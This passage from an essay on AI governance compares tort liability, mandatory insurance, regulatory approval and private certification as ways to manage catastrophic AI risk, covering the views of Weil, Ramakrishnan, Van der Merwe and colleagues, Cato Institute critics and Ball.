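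Weil accepts this limit. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that developers might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large ones. He proposes basing the award partly on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer gains most from precautions that reduce both.

The award would also be hard to obtain under current law. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times the victim's loss. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages. Legislators could change these rules. Some critics doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Weil replies that regulators have to make a similar estimate before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a good answer to people who prefer approval, but it does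 not make the jury's estimate reliable.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover itself could not release the model. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid", and it would make insurers something like approval authorities.

Insurance has a mixed record. Private insurers did not always inspect British boilers carefully, and for early American reactors, insurers offered to cover less than 1% of the worst loss considered. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could price AI catastrophes, and note that insurers usually insist on a cap on coverage. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion policy would cover only a tenth of the $10 trillion harm.

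Weil rejects Congress's approach to nuclear power, which combined a liability cap with strict regulation, as a model for AI. He argues that engineers knew how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make AI safe at every level of ability, so developers should face the full risk. In February 2026 he was still proposing liability as the centre of AI governance, according to an event listing from Harvard College (2026).

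Liability would also do little about competition between developers. In one of Weil's examples, Meta releases an open model that helps Chinese companies catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous model to stay ahead. A court might hold OpenAI, but not Meta, responsible for the resulting harm.

### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, and would use liability to fill the gaps. They expect courts to move too slowly, since cases can take years and most settle without creating a precedent. They also worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that underestimate the danger. Massengill and Boeing both seem to have made this mistake.

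Later in 2024 Ramakrishnan took a position closer to Weil's, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being. He thought detailed regulation was premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought these abilities were emerging, and called liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

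He worries most that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. If a developer investigates whether its model can help make a biological weapon, the results could become evidence against the developer. The 1976 chemicals law discouraged testing in the same way. The problem is worse for AI because developers have most of the expertise, and society depends on them to discover the risks.

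Ramakrishnan suggests legislators could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not used independent evaluators. But he doubts these measures would be enough. He wants a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, with officials or independent experts checking the work before anyone is hurt. Such a duty would not have to be an approval system, since the checkers might have no power to stop a release.

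### Opposition to any gate

The Cato Institute and other libertarian critics oppose approval because it is slow and open to political abuse. The objection to slowness is stronger for AI because the technology develops quickly. A regulator that delayed a model for ten months would delay its use in medicine or in finding software flaws, and most of the people who would have benefited would never know. The Fable order supports the objection about political abuse, since the government acted without published criteria.

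But the order also shows that rejecting a formal approval system does not guarantee unrestricted release. Critics who prefer to rely on lawsuits still have to explain why a firm facing $10 million of liability would spend enough to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. They might reply that catastrophes of that size are much less likely than the example assumes, but nobody currently has good enough data to settle that disagreement.

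Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from liability when customers misuse their models.

Voluntary inspection has usually missed the people who need it most, as with British boilers and early American pilots. The protection from lawsuits would give developers a stronger reason to join, but it would also take legal claims away from bystanders, who never agreed to the bargain. Certifiers might also compete by being lenient, as Europe's car approval authorities had reason to do.

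Developers can already get some protection by following good practice. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary standards have legal force even without a new law, because courts consider industry standards when deciding whether a company was negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that certified companies would have little reason to improve on the standards if certification gave them complete protection, which is a serious drawback while the standards are so new.
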